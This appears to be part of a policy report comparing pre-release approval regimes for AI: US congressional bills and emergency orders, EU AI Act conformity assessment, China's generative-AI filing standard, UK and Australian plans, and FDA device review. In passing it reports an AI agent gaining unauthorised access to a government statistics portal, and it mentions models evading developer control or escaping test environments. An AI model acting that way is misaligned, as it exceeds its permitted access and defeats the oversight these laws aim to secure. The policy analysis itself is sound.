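MONITOR comes closest to a full certification gate because a developer would need a positive decision before each release of a covered model. In September, Senator Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

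SAFE AI covers more. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, because a model could already escape its test environment or speed up the development of its successor at that stage. The regulator could require a company to keep meaningful human oversight and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

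A government that employs its own evaluators avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay the firms that assess them, but it has to recruit those evaluators. It also places testing and decision-making in the same department, so a secretary who wanted a particular result could pressure the people producing the evidence. MONITOR and FRONTIER separate the two jobs but rely on private assessors.

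The bills would also take effect at different speeds. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. The delay would also let the secretary stop a model before the regular safety standards applied, which is close to the situation Anthropic faced in June. Congress could reduce this risk by writing an interim standard into the law.

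The July version of FRONTIER would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors and the minimum requirements for company frameworks. MONITOR's approval requirement would also depend on private assessors, since a regulator can't sensibly base decisions on their evidence until qualified assessors exist.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The July version of FRONTIER would also have overridden state laws, within narrower limits.

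SAFE AI is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Obernolte, also a Republican, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

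### Emergency orders and appeals

A power to block releases needs time limits on its orders and a way to challenge them. According to a summary of the July FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some dangers that OpenAI's framework doesn't count as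 severe could therefore justify a federal order.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order can last 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and can last 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
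5. The developer can then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had no such published conditions in June. A developer that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

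The July bill also made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have limited the use of export controls as a substitute. But the bill might not have prevented the Fable 5 directive, because officials could have cited a less extreme threat to national security.

The SAFE AI sponsors also promise due process alongside government oversight, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A developer that challenges an emergency order is trying to restart something the government stopped, but under a release licence such as MONITOR's, a developer still waiting for approval may have no decision to challenge. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for decisions as well as a right to appeal refusals.

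Emergency orders are also a poor substitute for a certification gate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. It also warned that the private assessment market would take years to set up, while the bill's limits on state law would apply immediately. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still has no binding federal safety standards.

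### When reviewers run out of time

Whether developers need approval to release a model, or can release it unless the regulator blocks it, matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose developers plan to release 20 models in a year, two of them dangerous. The regulator has time to review only 12 before their planned release dates and chooses them at random. Its reviews catch 80% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one.

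| | Approval required | Release allowed unless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released on schedule | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Safe models held up by the backlog | 7.2 | 0 |

These are expected numbers, and the quality of the reviews is the same in both columns. If developers need approval, an understaffed regulator delays the eight models it hasn't reviewed. If the regulator only has the power to block, those eight models are released, including on average 0.8 dangerous ones, which are false passes.

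Reviewing the most capable models first would improve both results. A legal deadline would help developers plan, but if a release goes ahead automatically when the deadline passes, it no longer needs approval, and the reviewer can only block it before then.

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton, who wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. He also notes that developers release new models every few months, while government agencies can take years to reach decisions. A mandatory gate run on CAISI's current budget would probably lead to long queues, superficial reviews, or both.

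### What companies have proposed

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. It also asked for common testing protocols, independent assessment, monitoring for misalignment and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI supported four California bills on AI and described its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states create a standard that Congress can later adopt.

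This is notable support for gates from a company that would have to pass them. But a gate's strictness depends on its criterion and who decides whether it has been met, and a developer can support gates in general while opposing any version that would stop its next model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that an earlier OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods don't yet exist. Congress would therefore have to order the requirements so that standard evaluation methods come before the audits that use them.

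Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would make it much harder to block a release. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

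The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft is about the same as in the July FRONTIER Act. The main difference is who has to go to court. Under FRONTIER, the secretary could stop a model, and the developer could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators' findings. The court would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

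Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

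For risks as large as those in the draft, it makes more sense to let the government act first, with a short order that expires unless a court extends it, than to wait for a judge. If the model is dangerous, people are exposed to it while the court deliberates, whereas users lose only a few weeks of access if a safe model is wrongly suspended. Anthropic's wish for a judge is understandable, since it received an order with no published standard, but it also has an obvious interest in limiting the power that the government used against it.

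### The case for and against mandatory approval

Supporters of mandatory approval say developers have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to release their own models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked the government to set binding safety standards. The groups cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and called for mandatory, independent evaluations of models before developers deploy them internally or externally. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

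Supporters also argue that a law would be more predictable than the current system. This argument appeals even to some sceptics. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether the government should intervene in releases at all, but argues that any intervention should follow a fair, stable and transparent process. However, predictability depends on published criteria, and a law that gave officials broad discretion would formalise the existing uncertainty rather than reduce it.

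Political misuse is a serious risk either way. Before the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon a model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, since, he says, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. The question is fair, but the evidence for a predisposition is thin. He supports the comparison with an article about coding agents, which can't establish that the two models were equally useful to attackers or equally easy to jailbreak.

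A licensing law would give officials a formal power that a future administration could abuse. Opponents especially worry that someone close to the White House would make the decisions, and the informal reporting by federal testers that PBS News described in November makes that worry more credible. But the Fable 5 case shows that the government can already stop a model without such a law. If Congress requires written findings, fixed criteria and judicial review, and prevents officials from blocking releases by other means, they could have less room for favouritism under a licensing system than they have now.

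Opponents also fear that a gate would protect the largest companies from competition. Smaller companies would find it harder to afford compliance, but a bill can limit this problem by covering only the biggest developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did with its strictest duties. Unequal access to the tests and models is harder to address. A company that has read the secret testing framework can prepare for it, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Ropes & Gray adds that the choice of trusted partners could give some businesses early access to the most capable models. Publishing the framework would remove much of the advantage in preparing for tests, with little downside, and Congress could make early access fairer by requiring public criteria for choosing partners.

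## Certification rules in the European Union, China and other countries

The US Congress is still debating whether AI developers should need approval before they release a model. The European Union has passed a law that requires certification before sale for certain uses of AI, but that part doesn't apply yet. China already has a gate for chatbots and other generative AI services open to the public. Neither the European nor the Chinese gate focuses on hacking or biological weapons, the main dangers in the American debate, so a product could pass either one without anyone measuring its abilities in those areas.

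### The steps to a CE mark

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that requires an outside assessment under EU product law, or a safety component of such a product. These products include lifts and many medical devices.

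Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before putting it on the EU market, the company has to do the following:

1. Classify the software. Hiring is on the list, so it is high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, if the maker documents its reasons and registers the system, but not systems that profile people, as this one does.
2. Set up a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting.
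3. Write technical documentation that explains how the software works, what data trained it, how it did in tests and how people will oversee it.
4. Assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the company legally responsible for the claim, and keep it for ten years.
6. Add the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements.
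7. Register the company and the software in an EU database.

For hiring software, step 4 is "internal control", in which the company assesses itself. Under *Annex VI* of the EU AI Act, the company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to review the assessment before the software goes on sale, though national authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

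The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, among other things, but they set no pass mark. Accuracy, for instance, only has to be "appropriate", and the maker is the first to decide what that means.

### Who may certify their own system

The EU AI Act's *Article 43* sets the route for each kind of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
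|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometrics, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the maker hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires |

Biometrics here means identifying people at a distance, categorizing them by their physical features, or reading their emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the notified body.

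Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. These standards are supposed to define words like "appropriate" precisely enough for a tester to check. They also affect who does the checking, because the maker of a face recognition system can certify itself only if standards exist and it has applied them in full. Similarly, if a product law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following standards, they can do so for a product with AI in it only if they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

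When a notified body is needed, the maker normally chooses and pays it, which creates a conflict of interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changes this for a small group of systems. These are mainly systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the general-purpose model they run on, and systems that are part of a very large online platform. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the maker applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it at once if the body does a poor job. The maker still pays the body directly, but presumably can't choose a lenient one.

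The amendments also require notified bodies to state more specifically which technologies they can assess, using a list that separates generative AI from, for example, image-processing systems. The list includes "agentic AI" under emerging technologies. This should make it harder for a firm whose experience is in face recognition to assess an AI agent, if the national authorities that designate these bodies check their claims properly.

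### Substantial modifications

A certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the hiring company adapted its software to choose which employees to dismiss, the software would have a new purpose and need a new assessment.

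Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A certificate for a frontier model could similarly include an approved change plan.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the hiring software sends each application to a general-purpose model, and the model's developer updates it. The rankings might change even though the hiring company hasn't changed its own code. Whether the company must reassess the software depends on whether the update affects compliance, which it can't know without running tests. The company certified itself, so it also makes this judgment, and it would save money by concluding that nothing important had changed.

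### The dates now in force

None of these steps is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but the July amendments postponed both dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start for the listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under certain product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
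| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. This is a reasonable cause, because a gate without a usable criterion or enough assessors would mostly produce queues. Some of the classification rules are also unsettled. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the Commission has issued only draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

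The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules start in December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company whose product might fail certification therefore has a reason to launch it before then and to avoid major improvements later, since these would bring the product under the rules.

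The amendments removed machinery from this procedure. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act requires the hiring company to certify its software, but developers can release the models underneath such products without anyone's approval.

The Act instead places duties on the developer, which are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

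The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that the Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to internal systems, and that developers must remove technical restrictions that obstruct an evaluation. Breaches can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules formally allow much better access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

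But the power applies mainly after release. A dangerous model can reach the public before an evaluator examines it, which is too late if someone has already copied published weights. Mills adds that the EU hasn't specified which evaluation methods would satisfy the Act, so developers mostly choose their own.

### Filing in China

In China, the provider of a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching the service to the public. In practice, the filing is closer to a licence than a notice, because the regulator can decline to accept it.

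In China, the provider first assesses its own service, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office with supporting material such as its test questions and blocked keywords. Officials can ask for changes or try out the service before the national office completes the filing. A product built on a model that has already been through this process usually needs only a simpler local registration. The rules apply to public services, so they don't cover an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

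The test criteria come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard has three main tests of a model's answers.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
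| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Providers have to update all three banks at least once a month. A model that refused every question would meet one of the two refusal limits and fail the other. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't avoid political trouble by making its model refuse all political questions.

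### What the Chinese numbers measure

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are mainly political or concern public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

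No item on the list specifically addresses helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a network, although "endangering national security" might cover some such answers. The tests also measure a model's replies to set questions rather than its capabilities, so a model with Astra's hacking skills could pass all three.

The 90% figure applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, and many of the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so it is less lax than it looks for a test of illegal content. A bigger problem is that it is an average across all the questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political risk and each kind of discrimination. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give a bad answer to all 50 on one risk and still score 97.5%.

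Under China's standard, the provider builds the question banks and can run the tests itself, while regulators and outside evaluators use the standard as a reference. The standard also suggests that providers train their models on a bank of risky questions and then retest them. If those questions overlap with the ones in the assessment, a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. After an important update, the standard requires only another in-house assessment. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the assessment, were among the organisations that drafted the standard. Companies commonly help to write standards and bring expertise, but their involvement here gives them a say in how hard the test is.

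The legal force of these numbers is not entirely clear. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and although the 90% requirement is in the main text, the refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Tech Jack Solutions, a website on technology compliance, explains that regulators refer to such standards when they enforce AI rules, so a provider would be unwise to ignore either the requirement or the refusal rates. CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid updates in its AI industry.

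The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of services that have completed filing, but the lists leave out failed, withdrawn and pending applications, so outsiders can't work out how often the process stops or delays a service. A long list of successes could mean that the requirements are easy to meet, or that providers fix their services until they pass.

### Australia's planned evaluations

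Australia is preparing a law after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the rules would require companies to report security breaches and frontier models to undergo independent checks.

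Australia's other planned duties include risk assessments, security controls during development and deployment, and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government hadn't set a date for the bill when it announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Mills expects the bill in early 2027, with civil penalties still to be specified (*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026).

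Requiring an AI system to be evaluated does not by itself create a certification gate. Much depends on whether anyone has the legal power to refuse its release.

### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain has one of the most experienced public testers, AISI, but no law that requires developers to use it. Developers give it early access by agreement and decide what to do with its findings.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law that the committee wants to close. The missing provisions include independent verification, safety evidence before release, a legal right of access to models and a power to stop a dangerous system.

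On 6 December, Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing before release. He said that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid making them harder to get (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He also said that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, which limits what one country's law can do (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

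Reynolds is right that Britain can't stop an American company from building a model, but it could still set conditions for selling one in Britain. His argument therefore depends on whether developers would rather leave than comply. Australia may soon provide some evidence, since it is a smaller market than Britain and its government presents mandatory duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. The fear of losing access will be less convincing if the leading developers stay there under the new law, but Reynolds will have a stronger case if they delay their models or leave.

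### When another government controls access

A more immediate weakness of Britain's current system is that it depends on Washington as well as on the developers. In 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. By October it had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That article is a Reuters summary of a *Telegraph* story, and neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had commented when it appeared, so the reasons and exact dates are unclear.

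While the request stood, a developer that wanted British testing had to choose between AISI and its own government. AISI had no legal right to the models and could only wait. If a British minister had relied on AISI's results to decide about a release, a decision in another country could have cut off that evidence.

A British law requiring tests before sale would remove only part of this dependence. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but it couldn't force an American company to hand one over if the US government objected. The June directive on Fable 5 shows that the US government can order companies to act, not just ask them, and a similar order could keep an unreleased model from British testers. Britain would then have to block the model or allow it in untested. An agreement between the two governments that guaranteed access would help more than the law alone, though either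 side could still break it.

### What a pass means in each system

| System | What a pass shows | Who decides | Is a pass needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The product meets the Act's requirements for its stated purpose | Usually the maker, sometimes with a notified body | Yes, once the rules start |
| EU, general-purpose models | There is no pass, though the Commission can act against a model | The developer | No |
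| China, public services | The service met content rules and the regulator accepted its filing | The regulator | Yes |
| Australia, proposed | Not yet defined | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Britain | There is no pass, only test findings | The developer | No |

The two existing kinds of pass are evidence of very different things. A CE mark on hiring software would be evidence that its maker had considered matters such as biased training data and human oversight, while a Chinese filing is evidence that a service mostly avoids prohibited content. An Australian regulator could not use either to determine whether a model can attack a hospital's network.

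### Accepting another country's certificate

Developers would save time and money if they could certify a model once and release it everywhere. A country could partly allow this by accepting foreign test results, go further by accepting foreign assessors, or fully allow it by accepting foreign certification decisions.

Test results are the easiest part of certification for countries to share. If AISI measures how well a model hacks, Australia could use the measurement and still apply its own limit. Australia's regulator would need the raw results and full details of the configuration tested, because the Australian product might have different filters.

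The AI Act already allows an assessor in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of a notified body, if the assessor meets equivalent requirements. It would judge products by the EU's rules, not its own country's. The EU and Australia have had a broadly similar arrangement for some other products since the 1990s. Such an arrangement spares manufacturers a second set of tests abroad, but each side keeps its own criteria.

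Accepting a foreign decision requires much more trust, because the two countries must have roughly the same requirements for a pass. Europe has no reason to adopt China's list of political risks. It also couldn't sensibly accept a pass under the US testing framework while that framework is unpublished. Even a published European criterion might not be enough for another country, since for most high-risk systems only the maker will attest that the system meets it.

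Recognising another country's passes also changes the error rates. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing in each of two countries, and their decisions are independent. If each country requires its own pass, the model has a 4% chance of entering both. If a pass in one counts in both, and a developer that fails in one can try the other, the chance rises to 36%. This is a form of the resubmission problem, because the second country gives the developer a second attempt. Countries that recognise each other's passes should therefore share their refusals too, and require a developer to disclose every earlier application for the same model.

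## How medical devices are reviewed before sale

Most of the gates described so far are too new to have much of a record, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices before sale since 1976. Researchers can therefore study decades of recalls to see what it missed. The agency has also dealt with AI for years, and by September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, MedTech Dive reported.

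Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative jobs such as scheduling and billing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

### Four routes to the market

The FDA first sorts each type of device by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). The class, and whether a similar device is already on sale, determine the review route.

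| Route | Question | Usual evidence | FDA's target time | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (most Class I types, some Class II) | Does the device belong to an exempt type? | None before sale, though the maker must register and follow the FDA's general rules | None | The maker can start selling |
| 510(k) clearance (most other Class II types) | Is the device substantially equivalent to one legally on sale? | A comparison of use and design, with laboratory or software tests | 90 days | Cleared, or not equivalent |
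| De Novo classification (new types of low or moderate risk) | Can the FDA's controls make this new type reasonably safe and effective? | Tests of the device itself, often with clinical data | 150 days | Granted, or declined |
| Premarket approval (Class III) | Is there reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective? | Clinical evidence, plus details of design and manufacture | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | Approved, sometimes with further studies required, or refused |

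The targets count only the FDA's own review time. They exclude the time an application spends on hold while the agency waits for more information, so a company may wait much longer. A company whose 510(k) fails can return with better evidence or try one of the two more demanding routes.

In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to ContaCT, Viz.ai's software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. No similar product existed. The company's evidence included a comparison of the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 existing scans. The decision created a new device type, so later competitors could use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with ContaCT. The first device of a type can therefore face a fuller review than later ones.

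The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has usually put AI devices in Class II and cleared them through 510(k). This pathway requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

### What substantial equivalence compares

In a 510(k) application, the maker must name an older device, called the predicate, that has the same intended use as the new one. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and test data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker needs a new clinical trial only if these comparisons leave an important question unanswered, and most applications don't include one.

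This saves a lot of pointless work, since a maker that changes the length of a catheter shouldn't have to prove again that catheters are useful. But the criterion is relative, so a cleared device is only as good as the one it resembles. Many early predicates were on sale before 1976 and were never reviewed.

Small differences can also add up. If reviewers accept any device that is at least 97% as accurate as its predicate, then after ten generations a device could be only 74% as accurate as the first one (0.97¹⁰), even though no reviewer accepted a drop of more than 3%.

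Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced a real chain of this kind in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*. DePuy had sold an artificial hip without testing it in a clinical trial, and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The hip's ancestry included 95 devices from more than five decades. In *Trials of Transvaginal Mesh Devices for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, Heneghan and colleagues (2017) did the same for vaginal mesh implants. They found 61 products whose clearance ultimately depended on two earlier ones, one of which its maker had recalled in 1999.

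These are cases that researchers picked because something had gone wrong, so they show how the 510(k) route can fail but not how often.

### Recalls by route

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious harm or death. Of these recalls, 71% involved devices from the 510(k) route, 19% involved devices with premarket approval and 7% involved exempt devices.

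Far more devices go through 510(k) clearance than premarket approval, so a fair comparison needs recall rates rather than counts. Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared the rates in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of about 28,500 devices that the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017. Makers recalled 11% of the devices cleared through 510(k) and 27% of those with premarket approval.

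This doesn't mean premarket approval is the weaker gate. It handles the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves, which doctors watch closely. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the device in use. A fair comparison would send similar devices down both routes, but the FDA assigns routes by risk, so no such data exist.

Comparing devices within one route avoids part of the problem. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, found that a cleared device was about six times as likely to be recalled in the most serious class if its predicate had been. Part of the difference is probably because some kinds of device are riskier than others. Even so, the finding suggests that requiring extra evidence from any maker that relies on a recalled predicate would be an easy improvement.

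All these studies count false passes that somebody noticed. None of them counts the safe devices that the gate kept from patients.

### The evidence behind AI devices

*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published clinical evidence on 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and found none for 226, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Makers may have given the FDA evidence that they never published, so its review may have been better than the public record suggests, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't see that evidence.

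Medical Device Network reported that many AI devices on the US market rely on tests on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that the FDA considers these poor predictors of how a device will behave in a working clinic.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been the subject of a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before sale could have caught some of the faults. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial, but neither had most of the others, so these figures can't show how many recalls trials would have prevented.

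### European review by notified bodies

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body for a certificate, as the implant maker PIP did. The notified body decides whether to issue it, rather than a central agency like the FDA. Makers have to evaluate clinical evidence for every device, but they can sometimes use studies of an equivalent product.

AI devices often reach European patients first. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* cites a review in which 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the EU and only 8% in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorised just one of 26 digital pathology devices on sale in Europe and Britain. The article's two authors work with Harrison.ai, a company that wants the American rules changed. The availability figures also don't show whether the devices benefit patients. The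 gap could exist because the FDA rejects good devices, because Europe approves bad ones, or because companies never applied to the FDA. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients treated with the devices that only Europe allows.

### Approving changes in advance

Device law is based on the assumption that a product stays much the same after review. A maker that wants to make a significant change generally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. This requirement works better for a metal hip implant than for software that its maker could retrain every month.

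In a predetermined change control plan, a device's maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can later make those changes without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency accepted the first such plans around 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

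Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules in scans. Its plan might let the company retrain the software every three months on scans from new hospitals, but release an update only if it finds at least 92% of the nodules in a reserved set of scans. The plan wouldn't let the company add a feature that finds broken ribs, because the FDA hasn't reviewed any evidence about that use.

The plan works because the company knows in advance what will change and can use a number to check whether the change was harmless. Generative models weaken both conditions. One new version of a language model can alter answers on thousands of subjects, and a good score on nodules is no evidence about the rest. Many such devices also run on another company's general-purpose model, and *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials,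 2026) points out that the model's developer may update it on its own initiative. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance can drift without any identifiable change, while the FDA's quality rules require new checks only when the design changes.

Systems that keep learning by themselves after sale would be harder still to review. The Norwegian Directorate of Health noted that the FDA had not approved any such system as of November 2024.

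### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither a rule nor draft guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years.

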